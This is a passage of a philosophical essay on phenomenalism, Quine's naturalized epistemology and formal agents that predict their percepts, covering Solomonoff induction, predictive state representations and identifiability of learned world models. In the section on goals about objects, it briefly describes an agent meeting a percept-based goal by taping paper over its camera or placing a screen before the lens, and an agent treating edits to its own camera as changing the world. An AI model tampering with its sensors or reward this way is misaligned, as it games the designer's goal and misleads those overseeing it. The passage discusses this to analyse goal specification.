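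Fodor answered that people switch between the duck and the rabbit by attending to different parts of the drawing. He thought that adjusting to the lenses was a special ability, which animals need to coordinate eye and hand as they grow, and that nobody had shown a similar effect from learning physics. He is right to separate the two, because Hanson and Kuhn's argument requires that *theories* alter perception, and practice with lenses is not a theory. Churchland is right about shared assumptions, but they make observation fallible for everyone alike and don't make scientists with different theories see different things.

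By the 2010s, psychologists had published many experiments that seemed to favour Churchland. In one, people wearing a heavy backpack judged a hill to be steeper. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed this work in 2016 and concluded that none of it showed that beliefs, desires or intentions change what people see. They traced the results to a few recurring faults, such as confusing perception with judgement or memory, overlooking the effects of attention, and letting people guess what the experimenter wanted. When Frank Durgin and colleagues told people that the backpack held equipment for measuring their muscles, they no longer judged the hill to be steeper.

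In Firestone and Scholl's best test, people holding a wide rod adjusted one gap to match the width of another. If the rod makes gaps look narrower, it should do so for both gaps, and the two effects should cancel out. People holding the rod still set the adjustable gap narrower, so the effect could not have come from how the gaps looked.

Most later work, though not all, has gone the same way. Valenti and Firestone (2019) tested the claim that grey bananas look slightly yellow because people know that bananas are yellow, an effect much like Duncker's leaf. They asked people to pick the odd one out of three coloured shapes, and the choices did not match how the shapes should have looked if the claim were true. In 2025, Dorsa Amir and Firestone argued against the idea that people acquire the Müller-Lyer illusion by growing up among rectangular buildings, citing evidence that some animals are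 subject to it, as are children who have just gained their sight through surgery.

On the other side, Albert Powers and colleagues (2017) repeatedly paired a tone with a picture until some people reported hearing the tone when only the picture appeared. This looks like an effect on perception itself, and it was stronger in people who already heard voices. But these people had learned a simple association, which is far less complex than a theory like Kepler's astronomy. Fodor's position is the better supported one for theories, but it is doubtful for expectations that people build up by repetition.

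Even if Hanson and Kuhn were right about perception, phenomenalists could still say that a table consists of actual and possible experiences, whatever causes them. Chisholm's argument against translation does not depend on Hanson and Kuhn's view, though the view would add another example. Someone expecting ordinary cards might not see red when she glanced at a red six of spades.

Theory-laden observation is a more serious problem for the claim about justification. In Susanna Siegel's example, Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry, and her belief makes his neutral face look angry to her. She then treats how he looks as evidence that he is angry. If this happened often, experience would be a poor check on belief, but the experiments so far give little reason to think that people are often in Jill's position. Phenomenalists are also no worse off here than realists, who rely on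 how Jack looks too. A formal agent with a fixed alphabet of percepts avoids this particular problem if its hypotheses cannot alter the symbols it receives.

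## Quine's naturalized epistemology

Sellars thought that scientists can question any claim, but not all of them at once. Quine had reached a similar view a few years earlier by considering what a failed prediction shows. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) argued that we can test statements about the world against experience "only as a corporate body", not one at a time. This thesis, called holism, is an objection to phenomenalism as a claim about meaning. In 1969 it led Quine to propose that a science of human beings should replace the traditional theory of knowledge.

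### What a failed prediction shows

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already defended holism about physics. Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, uses Newton's theory of light as an example. Newton thought that light consists of tiny projectiles, which transparent bodies attract and repel. If light meets the surface of water at an angle *i* and continues at an angle *r*, his system implies that

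sin *i* / sin *r* = speed in water / speed in air.

The left-hand side is about 1.33, so light should travel a third faster in water than in air. In 1850 Léon Foucault compared the two speeds and found that light travels more slowly in water.

Newton's prediction depends on at least three statements:

- Light consists of projectiles.
- Water acts on the projectiles as Newton supposed.
- Foucault's apparatus shows correctly where light travels faster.

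Each of the three statements may be true or false, which gives eight combinations. Foucault's result rules out only the combination in which all three are true, and light still consists of projectiles in three of the other seven. François Arago, who had suggested the experiment, seems to have thought it would refute the projectile theory. Duhem replied that physicists who cared enough about projectiles could have built another projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result. He compared a physicist to a doctor, who has to find the cause of an illness from its effects on the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and examine each wheel.

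Duhem did not think that any rule could tell scientists which statement to give up. In the end, as Ivanova explains, he left this to their intuition. But probabilities can sometimes locate the error. Suppose a woman believes that there is a brick house at the end of Elm Street (*H*) and that she is standing there (*A*), but sees no brick house. Before looking, she gave *H* a probability of 0.6 and *A* a probability of 0.95, and took them to be independent. If she would see a brick house only if both were true, the probability of seeing none was 1 − 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.43. Afterwards, the probability of *H* should be

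0.6 × 0.05 / 0.43 ≈ 0.07,

while that of *A* falls only to about 0.88. She should conclude that there is probably no such house.

If she were new to the town and had given *A* a probability of only 0.3, the same experience would have lowered the probability of *H* only from 0.6 to about 0.51. So experience can count against a single statement, but how much depends on the person's other beliefs. This is enough for Quine's view that a statement is linked to particular experiences only by our tendency to revise it, rather than other statements, when those experiences surprise us.

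Quine extended Duhem's claim about physics to all statements, writing in 1951 that the unit of empirical significance is "the whole of science". That is too strong, since Foucault's experiment on the speed of light did not test whether there are centaurs. By 1969 Quine held only that the unit is a substantial body of theory.

### Why single sentences have no translation

Quine accepted the verificationist view that the meaning of a statement is the difference its truth would make to possible experience. A phenomenalist might hope to write down this difference for "there is a brick house on Elm Street", even if it took a whole chapter. Quine objected that there is no definite difference to write down, however long the description, because the statement has definite consequences for experience only in combination with other statements. If we add that a woman with good eyes is facing the house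 in daylight, it implies that she will have the experience of seeing bricks, but this no longer follows if we also add that the builder covered the bricks with plaster.

Chisholm had used cases like this against C. I. Lewis. Holism explains why such cases are so easy to find, and why a longer list of conditionals would not help. Quine saw Carnap's failure to eliminate "is at" from his construction of physical space as another sign of the same problem.

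Quine allowed that someone might translate a whole theory into a statement of all the experiences it implies, though this would "translate the whole but none of the parts". Holism is therefore no objection to Bolender, who claims only that all the truths about experience together fix the physical facts. It refutes the stronger claim that each statement about a table has its own equivalent in experience. It also counts against the weaker claim that each statement has its own range of experiences that would make it more or less likely. According to Lam (2018), in *Why "is at"?*, Quine said forty years later that this weaker claim had been his real target, and that the demand for full translation was a straw man.

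Quine also used holism against the distinction between analytic and factual statements. A verificationist can define an analytic statement as one that any experience would confirm. But people can keep any statement if they change enough others. The woman on Elm Street could keep her belief in the brick house by deciding that she was hallucinating. People can also give up any statement. To simplify quantum mechanics, some physicists had proposed dropping even the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or not true. Carnap could reply that anyone who gives up "all bachelors are unmarried" has changed what he means by "bachelor". Quine would ask how to tell a change of meaning from a change of belief without already relying on the distinction.

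Quine still had to say what physical objects are, if not constructions out of experience. Russell had defined √2 as a class of fractions and hoped to treat tables similarly. Quine instead imagined people who know only fractions and find that their algebra becomes much simpler if they pretend there are irrational numbers too. He said people likewise posit physical objects because this simplifies the laws of experience, and that they cannot define the objects in terms of experience. He compared physical objects in this respect to Homer's gods, though he believed in the objects and not in the gods, because the objects are far more useful for prediction.

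### Deriving science and defining its terms

In *Epistemology Naturalized*, Quine (1969) separates two projects that empiricists had pursued together. The *doctrinal* project was to justify the truths of science by deriving them from experience. The *conceptual* project was to define scientific words, such as "body", in terms of experience.

Success in the conceptual project would not have been enough for the doctrinal one. Even if someone translated "all ravens are black" into a sentence about experience, it would still cover experiences nobody has had, so nobody could deduce it from the experiences people have had. Quine thought nobody had made progress on this problem since Hume.

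Philosophers had made progress on the conceptual side. Hume identified bodies with sense impressions. Jeremy Bentham later saw that one can explain a word by translating whole sentences that contain it, without finding anything for the word to name. Russell and Carnap added set theory, which let them use classes of experiences, classes of those classes, and so on. A complete translation into these terms would have shown that people could in principle do without physical concepts. But holism rules it out, and Carnap's later reduction sentences do not eliminate the terms they explain.

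Quine saw little point in a reconstruction that neither proves science nor eliminates its vocabulary. Such a reconstruction would be an invented story about how people might have got from experience to science, and he thought it better to find out how they actually do it.

### From receptors to a theory of the world

Quine's naturalized epistemology treats the human subject as a physical system. A psychologist controls the light and sound that reach the subject's eyes and ears, and records what the subject eventually says about a three-dimensional world and its history. Quine calls the input "meager" and the output "torrential". He thinks psychologists should find out how people get from the input to the output, and how far people's theories go beyond their evidence.

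For Quine, the input consists of triggered receptors, such as cells in the retina, and not of sense data. Light falls on the retina in two dimensions, but people see a three-dimensional world without noticing any inference. Philosophers who wanted to justify knowledge from what people are aware of had to start with the three-dimensional view. They also had to choose between starting with separate elements, as Mach did, and with whole experiences, as Carnap did. Quine can leave these old disputes to psychology because he counts whatever happens at the receptors as input, whether or not anyone is aware of it. Sellars's inconsistent triad doesn't apply either, because nobody supposes that a triggered cell in the retina is a piece of knowledge.

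Scientists also need sentences to report what they observe. Quine counts a sentence as an observation sentence if all speakers of the language give the same verdict on it when they receive the same stimulation. He first suggests a different definition, that people accept or reject an observation sentence on the basis of present stimulation alone. He gives this up because judging a sentence also requires stored information from having learned the language. Allowing only the information needed to understand the sentence would bring back the distinction between meaning and belief that he had rejected.

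On this definition, observation sentences are usually about bodies, since people readily agree about those. "There is a red cube on the table" qualifies more easily than a report of someone's private sensations, which fits Carnap's position in 1935. Hanson had pointed out that a physicist sees an X-ray tube where a beginner sees glass and wires. Quine's answer is that "That is an X-ray tube" may be an observation sentence among physicists, but not among all speakers of English. Observation sentences are the exception to holism, because each has its own range of stimulations that would lead people to accept it.

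A weakness of the definition is that two people have different receptors, with no obvious way to match the cells of one retina to those of another. In practice, "the same stimulation" seems to mean that both people are facing the same cube in the same light. If so, the definition depends more on the cube than on the receptors.

Quine held that epistemology and natural science contain each other, in different senses. Epistemology is part of science because it is a branch of psychology. But psychologists construct their whole science, including psychology, from stimulations of their sensory receptors like those of the people they study. Science is therefore also part of what epistemologists have to explain.

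### Is the study circular?

A psychologist who studies how people arrive at science uses science herself. Quine agreed that this would be a vicious circle if she wanted to derive science from something firmer. But he had given up that aim, and he thought that someone who only wants to understand how observation leads to science may use whatever she knows. He later added that doubts about the senses come from science. For example, people call it an illusion when a stick looks bent in water because they know the stick is straight.

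Stroud (1984), in *Naturalized Epistemology*, objects that a sceptic can assume science in order to refute it:

1. Either science gives us knowledge of the world or it does not.
2. If it does, we know from science that the senses provide too little to settle which of many theories is true.
3. In that case we do not know which theory is true, so science does not give us knowledge of the world.
4. So science does not give us knowledge of the world.

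Someone who accepts this argument can't then use science to explain how knowledge is possible. Quine conceded that the sceptic may argue this way, and replied only that she is "overreacting". He said experience might justify her doubts one day, if scientific predictions began to fail and predictions based on dreams began to succeed. Stroud answers that the sceptic is claiming that any amount of experience would fit many theories, not making a forecast.

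Step 3 is questionable because it assumes that people know something only if their evidence excludes every alternative, or at least that they have no reason to prefer a simpler theory to its rivals. Stroud's main objection does not depend on that step. Suppose a man believes there are 1,417 beans in a jar, although he has not counted them and nobody has told him. A researcher may know why he believes this and why the jar contains 1,417 beans, but she still has not explained how he came to be right, because she has found no connection between the beans and his belief. To find one, she needs to know about the beans independently of what he believes.

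Quine asks her to recognise that her own position is just like the man's. But then, Stroud argues, she must regard her beliefs about the jar, the man's receptors and her own receptors as further projections from stimulation. That leaves her nothing to compare her beliefs with. On Stroud's view, she can explain other people's knowledge in Quine's way only if she does not apply the same account to all her own beliefs.

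Stroud is right that nobody can compare all her beliefs with the world at once. But calling a belief a projection only describes how someone formed it, and she can still use it to test another. A vision scientist can discover that she is colour-blind by looking at a test card and comparing her answers with other people's. Her study relies on her sight but can still show that her sight is defective, so it isn't circular in a way that guarantees a favourable result.

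This defence works only for errors that would show up in experience. It does not help against the theory that a demon produces exactly the stimulations that science predicts. Quine thought that natural selection might explain why human habits of induction work so well, but he admitted that using this explanation to justify induction would be circular. The circularity is harmless if the aim is to explain how people arrive at their theories, but the explanation does not answer the sceptic.

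### Does it leave out justification?

Jaegwon Kim objected in 1988 that Quine had changed the subject. Evidence for a theory gives people some reason to believe it, but Quine's psychologist studies how stimulation *causes* beliefs, and careless beliefs have causes just as careful ones do. If she asks only about causes, Kim argued, she is not studying evidence. The failure to prove science from experience also doesn't imply that nobody can justify it in a weaker way, such as by showing that it is probable.

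In 1986 Quine answered a similar complaint by calling normative epistemology "a branch of engineering". An engineer uses physics to work out how to build a bridge that will stand, and someone who wants to predict what will happen can use psychology and statistics to work out how to reason. *How to Read "Epistemology Naturalized"* points out that Quine pursued normative questions from 1951 until *Pursuit of Truth* (1990), and that this work cannot sensibly count as psychology. This fits the comparison with engineering, since physics alone does not establish that anyone should build a bridge.

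Quine's reply helps explain why scientists should accept a report from someone who timed a pendulum and not one from someone who tossed a coin, a question that Neurath and Popper left open. The pendulum affects the eyes of the person timing it, so her report varies with how it swings, whereas the result of the coin toss does not. Anyone who wants to predict the next swing therefore has a reason to prefer her report.

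Quine's reply to Kim is less helpful when theories make the same predictions. An engineer would assume that Russell's unwatched dictaphone stayed in the room because that is simpler, but simplicity seems to be a reason to use a theory rather than to think it true. Quine would probably say that people who rely on a theory in all their reasoning already believe it and have no further standard by which to judge it. Kim's objection therefore shows that Quine's norms tell us what to believe only if usefulness for prediction is a reason for belief, but it does not show that Quine has no norms.

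### The reasoner and its evidence

If Quine's description of human beings is correct, a reasoner is part of the world it studies. A complete theory of that world has to include the reasoner's own receptors and the process that produced the theory. Designers of artificial reasoners call the corresponding problem naturalized induction. The reasoner's evidence is also an event in the world, with physical causes. When a woman's retina responds as it normally does to red light, she can ask whether a tomato or an electrode produced the response, and what she knows about eyes and electrodes may help her answer.

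A phenomenalist can accept both claims if, like Mach, she treats the observer's body the same way she treats tables. But she cannot use receptors to explain why there is any experience at all, because on her view receptors are themselves patterns in actual and possible experience. Quine can give this explanation because he starts with the physical world and does not try to derive it from anything else.

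## Which objections reach an agent that predicts its percepts

Quine starts with the physical world and treats a person's input as an event in it. Many formal models of artificial reasoners instead start with the input, as Mill and Carnap did. Because these models define the reasoner exactly, we can check whether the premise each objection to phenomenalism depends on is true of the reasoner.

### A predictor that acts

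At each step the agent emits an action *a* from one finite alphabet and receives a percept *e* from another. Its history *h* is the whole sequence of actions and percepts so far. A hypothesis is a computer program ν that takes any history and next action and gives a probability ν(*e* | *h*, *a*) to each percept that might follow. At the start, each program has the weight

*w*(ν) = 2<sup>−ℓ(ν)</sup>,

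where ℓ(ν) is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. When a percept *e* arrives, the agent multiplies each program's weight by the probability that the program gave to *e*, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to one:

*w*′(ν) = *w*(ν) ν(*e* | *h*, *a*) / Σ<sub>μ</sub> *w*(μ) μ(*e* | *h*, *a*).

To predict the next percept, it averages the programs' probabilities using these weights.

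Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor of this kind, without actions, in 1964. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) sets out two results that explain its appeal. If one of the programs gives the true probabilities, the predictor's probabilities will almost certainly converge to them. And if the loss on each percept is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability assigned to it, the predictor's total loss exceeds that of any program ν by at most −log<sub>2</sub> *w*(ν), the program's length. Once the agent can act, the first result covers only the actions it takes, so an agent that never touches a lamp may never learn what the lamp does.

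No machine could run this agent exactly. Suppose that a computer program *p* predicted as well as the ideal agent does. A second program could then compute *p*'s prediction at every step and output whichever symbol *p* gave no higher probability than the other. This sequence is computable, but *p* would never learn to predict it. Sterkenburg traces this argument to Putnam, who used a similar one against Carnap's inductive logic. The agent is therefore an ideal, which makes it a good test case because an objection that applies to it does not depend on a shortage of computing power.

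A program may contain hidden states that look like objects. One program might store the position and colour of a table, keep them fixed while the camera points elsewhere, and calculate each camera image from them. Another might read the same images from an enormous list. No percept can distinguish them, so the first program keeps the advantage it had from being shorter.

### Tests in place of hidden states

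A phenomenalist would prefer a model without a hidden table. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, describe models that refer only to actions and percepts. A *test* is a sequence of actions and percepts, and its probability is the chance of receiving those percepts if the agent takes those actions. The state of the system is a list of the probabilities of a few *core tests*, and a fixed calculation turns that list into the probability of every other test. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) expresses the same idea in terms of histories, where two histories lead to the same state if the core tests have the same probabilities after both.

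One of their examples has five positions in a row, which we can picture as squares with a counter on one of them. The action *float* moves the counter left or right with equal probability (at the right-hand end, it stays put instead of moving right) and always shows 0. The action *reset* puts the counter on the right-hand square, and shows 1 if it was already there and 0 otherwise. The counter starts on the right. An ordinary model would keep a probability for each square. The predictive model instead keeps the probability that *reset* would show 1 after a given number of floats:

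| Floats before the reset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

If the agent floats once, the first number drops out, the others move one place left, and a formula gives the new last number.

These entries closely resemble C. I. Lewis's conditionals about the doorknob. The history replaces the doorknob's appearance, and an exact probability replaces "in all probability". *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) claims that anyone who knows the expected outcomes of all possible tests knows everything there is to know about the state, which Mill could have accepted.

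The predictive model also improves on Lewis's endless list, because it calculates all the rest from five conditionals without mentioning squares. Singh and colleagues prove that a system with *k* hidden states never needs more than *k* core tests. They also cite a system that needs only three core tests but that no model with finitely many hidden states can reproduce.

In this small world we can translate single sentences. "The counter is on the middle square" is true exactly when the five probabilities are 0, 0, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25. But this works only because nothing else can vary. If the display can get stuck at 0, all five probabilities can be 0 whichever square the counter is on. The stuck display plays the same role as the numb fingers in Chisholm's argument. The predictive state still describes the whole system, including the display, but the sentence about the counter can no longer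 be translated on its own.

### A red wall or a red lamp

Chisholm's argument and others that appeal to the relativity of perception depend on the premise that each statement about an object is equivalent to some statement about experience. An example with two objects shows that the agent does not need this premise.

A camera faces a wall that is either white or red, under a lamp that gives either white or red light. The wall is white with probability 0.9 and the light is white with probability 0.8, independently. The camera reads white only if both are white. Suppose it reads red.

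| Wall | Lamp | Probability before | Camera | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | 0.72 | White | 0 |
| White | Red | 0.18 | Red | 9/14 |
| Red | White | 0.08 | Red | 4/14 |
| Red | Red | 0.02 | Red | 1/14 |

"The wall is white" implies nothing about the camera's reading unless we also say something about the lamp. This is not a problem for the agent, because it scores only whole cases, which specify both the wall and the lamp, and each case implies a definite reading. When the agent learns from a reading, the probability of "the wall is white" still falls from 0.9 to about 0.64, and that of "the lamp is white" falls from 0.8 to about 0.29. So Chisholm's argument does not count against the agent as a predictor, and Quine's holism fairly describes how it learns.

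The weights of the three surviving cases are in the ratio 9 to 4 to 1. If the agent only watches, the camera keeps reading red in all three cases, so each reading multiplies the weights by the same factor and the ratio never changes. The agent can find out which case is the actual one by combining two tests. If it fits a lamp that gives white light, the camera will read white only in the first case. If it holds a white card in front of the wall under the original lamp, the camera will read white only in the second.

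*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky 2026, working draft) adds two complications. An agent sometimes has to take an action that reveals nothing before it can take one that does, such as unlocking the cupboard that holds the spare lamp. If it values each action by what the next percept will reveal, it gives the unlocking no value. An agent can also make something predictable without learning about it. If it paints the wall red, it knows what colour the wall is now, but the odds on what colour it was before are still 9 to 5.

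Now suppose that the wall and the lamp are sealed behind glass, so that no action will ever reveal which of the three cases holds. A strict verificationist would say that there are no longer three cases. Whether the agent represents them as one hypothesis or three depends on what its designer counts as a hypothesis. Sterkenburg defines hypotheses as assignments of probabilities to sequences of percepts, so the three cases are one hypothesis under his definition, since each gives probability 1 to an endless run of red. If the designer counts programs instead, the cases can be three hypotheses with different weights, though the agent's predictions are the same either way.

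A contributor to an online discussion, *Deutsch and Yudkowsky on scientific explanation*, concludes that the programs are not hypotheses or beliefs, and asks what it could mean for one program to be more probable than another, other than that it is shorter. This is a reasonable question about an agent that only predicts, for which the number 9/14 would be just a step in a calculation. The number becomes something like a degree of belief about the wall if the agent also has to do something whose success depends on the wall, such as choosing a matching paint.

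The agent may have learned from other rooms, where it could change the lamps, that nine walls in ten are white. If it later finds that only half of all walls are white, the ratio in the sealed room becomes 1 to 4 to 1. So experience can bear on the sealed wall even though no test of it is possible. A verificationist can allow for this by counting evidence about other walls, but then "the wall is white" is no longer about the percepts that this wall would produce.

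Leitgeb's probabilistic criterion implies that a statement can lose its meaning once the agent has taken a reading. Before the reading, learning that the wall was white would have raised the probability of a white reading from 0.72 to 0.8, so the statement was meaningful. After the reading, if the agent regards the figures of 0.9 and 0.8 as settled, the statement makes no difference to the probability of any future percept. It is hard to believe that "the wall is white" lost its meaning when the camera read red. A verificationist could reply that the camera would have read white if the lamp had been white too, but that reply returns to Mill's possibilities of sensation. The agent is best described as a verificationist about learning but not about meaning. Percepts can never help it choose between hypotheses that make the same predictions about all percepts, but its definition does not imply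 that such hypotheses have the same content.

### Goals about objects

The need for translation returns when a designer wants the agent to bring something about. Suppose she wants it to make the wall white. If she can state goals only in terms of percepts, the obvious choice is "the camera reads white", but the agent can achieve that by taping white paper over the lens. She could also require the reading to turn red when the agent holds a red card against the wall, but a small screen in front of the lens could satisfy that condition and any others she added. She needs a condition on percepts that holds if and only if the wall is white, and Chisholm said that no such equivalence exists.

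*Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) shows how badly this can go even when nobody tampers with a sensor. Its agent moves along a corridor of five cells, picking up a load at one end and dropping it at the other. The agent earns a reward of 1 each time it arrives at the loading end empty or at the unloading end loaded. It can observe whether it is at the loading end, the unloading end or in between, but not whether it is carrying a load.

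There are ten hidden states, one for each combination of cell and load, but only five core tests, because no future percept depends on the load. The predictive state therefore does not distinguish loaded from empty in any cell. The closest reward that can be calculated from it is 0.5 for being at either end, loaded or not, and the plan that maximizes this reward is to go to one end and stay there. In simulations, this plan earned an average of 0.6 under the original reward, compared with 4.5 for the best plan under that reward and 1.2 for random moves. Baisero and Amato found that 8 of 63 test problems, most of them standard ones, had rewards that a predictive state could not represent accurately.

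The agent's past percepts do correctly define "loaded" in this corridor, because the agent is loaded if the last end it visited was the loading end. The definition would fail if loads sometimes fell off unnoticed. No condition on past or future percepts would then be equivalent to being loaded, but the designer would still want the loads delivered. Baisero and Amato solve the original problem by adding the expected rewards of future actions to the state, but the information about the load comes from the designer, who already knew about loads when she defined the rewards.

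The designer could instead state the goal in terms of the agent's model. In the comments on *Bridge Collapse* (2014), a post about agents that treat themselves as separate from the physical world, Bensinger first wrote that such an agent could value only patterns of sensory experience. When a reader objected that it might try to produce as many paperclips as possible according to its model, he agreed and pointed to a design of that kind. But he worried that the agent might regard editing its camera as a way of changing the world. The designer must also be able to find a part of the model that represents the wall, and Goodman's and Newman's objections bear on whether she can.

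### Features learned from similarity

Goodman's objection to Carnap assumes that the only information available is which experiences resemble each other. This assumption is false for the ideal agent, because its programs can use percepts in any computable way. But many real systems begin by learning features from similarity.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies a clear example. A neural network turns each image into a short list of numbers. Training makes the lists for two related images, such as successive frames of a video, as close as possible. It also keeps the numbers spread out in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, since otherwise the network could make all the lists identical. Like Carnap, the network has to recover qualities from the similarity between an earlier experience and a later one.

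Suppose that hidden variables such as position and brightness produce the images. The network succeeds if its numbers are those variables, or at least a simple function of them. Klindt and colleagues prove that it does if the variables are independent and Gaussian and each changes from frame to frame by

*z*′ = *ρz* + √(1 − *ρ*²) *η*,

where *η* is random noise and *ρ* is between 0 and 1. With *ρ* = 0.9, a variable has a correlation of 0.9 between frames, its square only 0.81 and its cube-like part 0.73. A network that distorts the variables therefore makes successive lists less alike, and training favours the undistorted ones. They also prove a converse: among worlds with independent variables, steady statistics and added noise, only Gaussian ones carry this guarantee.

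Even then, the network recovers the variables only up to a rotation. If the true variables are brightness *b* and position *p*, the network may learn

*u* = (*b* + *p*)/√2 and *v* = (*b* − *p*)/√2.

The distance between any two images is the same in both descriptions, so similarity gives no reason to prefer brightness and position to *u* and *v*. *DSReg* (2026) points out that each learned variable can remain a mixture of several true ones. This is Goodman's problem again, because the qualities can be wrong even when every similarity is correct. *DSReg* proposes a training method that recovers the true variables separately, but not their order or signs.

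The theorem also makes Carnap's reply to the companionship problem precise. He said experience had to be varied enough, and the theorem's corresponding assumption is that the variables are independent. If bright things were always on the left, nothing in the images would distinguish brightness from position.

How much the rotation matters depends on the goal. Klindt and colleagues prove that an agent makes the same plans with *u* and *v* as with the true variables if rotation doesn't change how plans are scored. This condition holds for getting close to a given target scene, but not for making the wall brighter, because the designer would have to know which combination of *u* and *v* is brightness.

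### Relabelled states

Newman's objection assumes that we know nothing about unperceived things except that some relation among them has a certain structure. Suppose one of the agent's programs has one variable for the wall and another for the lamp, with 0 for white and 1 for red. A second program swaps the two numbers for the wall throughout. It gives the same probabilities after every history and is about equally long, so neither the percepts nor the prior favour one program over the other. If each program implies only that *something* in the world has states that can be matched with its own, then, as Newman showed, it implies almost nothing beyond the percepts.

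A preference for short programs restores part of what is missing. A thousand things form a million ordered pairs, so listing an arbitrary relation among them takes a million bits, and few such relations have a much shorter description. A program that depends on one starts with a weight of around 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>, whereas "is next to" takes a few lines of code. Short programs thus play the role of David Lewis's natural relations. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and some hypotheses that are long in ours would be short in a language with "grue" as a basic word. An essay in Glass Bead objects to turning simplicity into a formal rule, partly on the grounds of arbitrariness. That is a fair complaint about the choice of language, but enough percepts will outweigh any fixed difference in length between two hypotheses unless they make the same predictions, as they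 do in Newman's problem.

Acting on the world also helps. Computer scientists ask when two models that fit the same data must be the same model, which they call the problem of identifiability. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extend the result about similarity to an agent whose actions affect the hidden variables. They assume that the next state is a linear function of the present state and the action, plus Gaussian noise. Two conditions then guarantee that the best model has the right variables and the right responses to actions, up to a rotation:

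- The least predictable direction among the hidden variables must be more predictable than the square of the most predictable one. If actions and present states account for 90 per cent of the variation in one variable, they must account for more than 81 per cent in every other. Otherwise a distorted copy of the first variable might be easier to predict than a second real one.
- The agent's actions must vary even when the state is the same. An agent that replaces the lamp whenever the wall looks red, and at no other time, cannot separate the effect of the new lamp from the effect of the earlier state.

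When an agent's actions vary only slightly, a model can predict very accurately what usually happens and still be badly wrong about what would happen if the agent acted differently.

Newman argued that Russell needed direct knowledge of at least one relation. The agent has something like this, because it knows which percepts follow which actions. Two worlds that would produce the same film but respond differently to a new lamp are therefore different for the agent. But the program with reversed numbers responds to every action exactly as the original does, so the agent cannot tell the two apart by acting.

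Researchers usually treat the remaining differences as harmless. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) defines success as recovering the right model up to an equivalence, which allows differences that preserve the model's intended meaning. This seems right for the reversed numbers, because two maps can show the same railway even if one calls a station A and the other calls it B. But somebody has to decide which differences are harmless, and a user of the map still needs to know which station is A. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) gives a method for recovering unrecorded actions from observations of several demonstrators. The method identifies the actions up to a single reshuffling of their labels, and it resolves the labels by assuming that the right ones are already known for some observations.

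The positive results also rest on assumptions about things nobody perceives. A world with Gaussian hidden variables could produce the same images as a world whose variables are distorted versions of them. No percept could rule out the second world, so the theorem excludes it by assumption. Newman's objection therefore reaches the agent if its hypotheses are only about structure and percepts, and the identifiability results avoid the objection by adding a claim about what sort of variables the world contains. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) suggests adding a more general claim, that the true mechanisms are those that stay the same when circumstances change, and connects it with structural realism. This claim is a good reason to reject a relation that someone assembled to fit past data, but the designer still cannot tell from it which variable stands for the wall. For that she needs to know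 how the wall affects the variable, which hypotheses about percepts alone do not include.

### Sensors and encodings

Sellars's inconsistent triad needs the premise that sensing something red is already knowing that it is red. That premise does not hold for the agent. When the symbol for red arrives, it changes the agent's weights, much as light makes a retinal cell fire, and its arrival need not count as knowledge.

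Sellars also thought that an observation supports a belief only for someone who already knows a good deal, and the agent fits this well. The red reading favours a red lamp over a red wall only because of what the agent already expects of lamps and walls. The agent can even have something like the knowledge of its own reliability that Sellars demanded, if it gives most of its weight to programs in which the camera is rarely wrong. The agent's definition cannot settle whether this gives it reasons or only a good imitation of them.

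The agent may doubt that the wall is red or that the camera works, but it still treats its percepts as given, because it updates as though it were certain which symbol arrived. Neurath would have objected that records can be wrong too, as Otto's were. No program in the agent's list describes an error in the stored history, because that history is defined as what arrived.

Theory-laden observation threatens justification only if beliefs can alter what is observed, as Jill's belief about Jack altered how his face looked to her. The agent's hypotheses cannot do this directly, but its designer's beliefs can. Suppose the designer installs a camera that corrects for coloured light on the assumption that the average colour of any scene is grey. This works well in a furnished room, where a white chair looks white under a red lamp. But a bare wall that fills the frame comes out grey whatever its colour.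 All four combinations of wall and lamp produce the same symbol, so their probabilities stay at 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02 however long the agent watches. Every agent with such a camera would agree about what it observed. Churchland made the same point about assumptions built into all human eyes.

Expectations can also affect where the agent looks. If it gives a low probability to anything interesting being on its left, it may never turn the camera that way, and so won't find out if it is wrong. The radiologists' failure to notice the gorilla is similar, except that they had looked at it.

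Networks that learn their own encoding come closer to Jill. The system that Klindt and colleagues study compares one list of numbers with another, rather than predicting images, and training shapes the process that produces both lists. Engineers require the lists to be spread out, because otherwise the easiest way to make them agree would be to give every image the same list. The system's predictions would then never fail, because it would no longer register any difference between images. Even with the requirement, what the system treats as its evidence depends partly on what it can predict.

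## Reasoners that model themselves as part of the physical world

The percept-predicting agent's hypotheses need not include its own camera, processor or memory. Naturalized induction is the problem of designing a reasoner that fits Quine's picture better by treating itself and its data as parts of the physical world it is learning about.

A physical theory describes particles or fields, while the reasoner's data are symbols such as "red". To test the theory, the reasoner also needs a *bridge hypothesis* about which physical states go with which percepts. Phenomenalists hoped to avoid needing one by defining the physical states in terms of experience.

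### Cai and the coloured tiles

In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Bensinger describes an imaginary reasoner called Cai, whose data are colours that arrive in groups of four:

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

(C is cyan, Y yellow and M magenta.) Cai has to predict the next group. It assumes that the world is a closed grid of nine tiles, each of them white, black or grey, which change according to fixed rules, and that Cai itself is the black tile in the middle. Tiles affect only the tiles directly above, below and beside them. Cai therefore supposes that the colours in each group come from its southern, western, northern and eastern neighbours, in that order. Two hypotheses fit the data:

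| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan |
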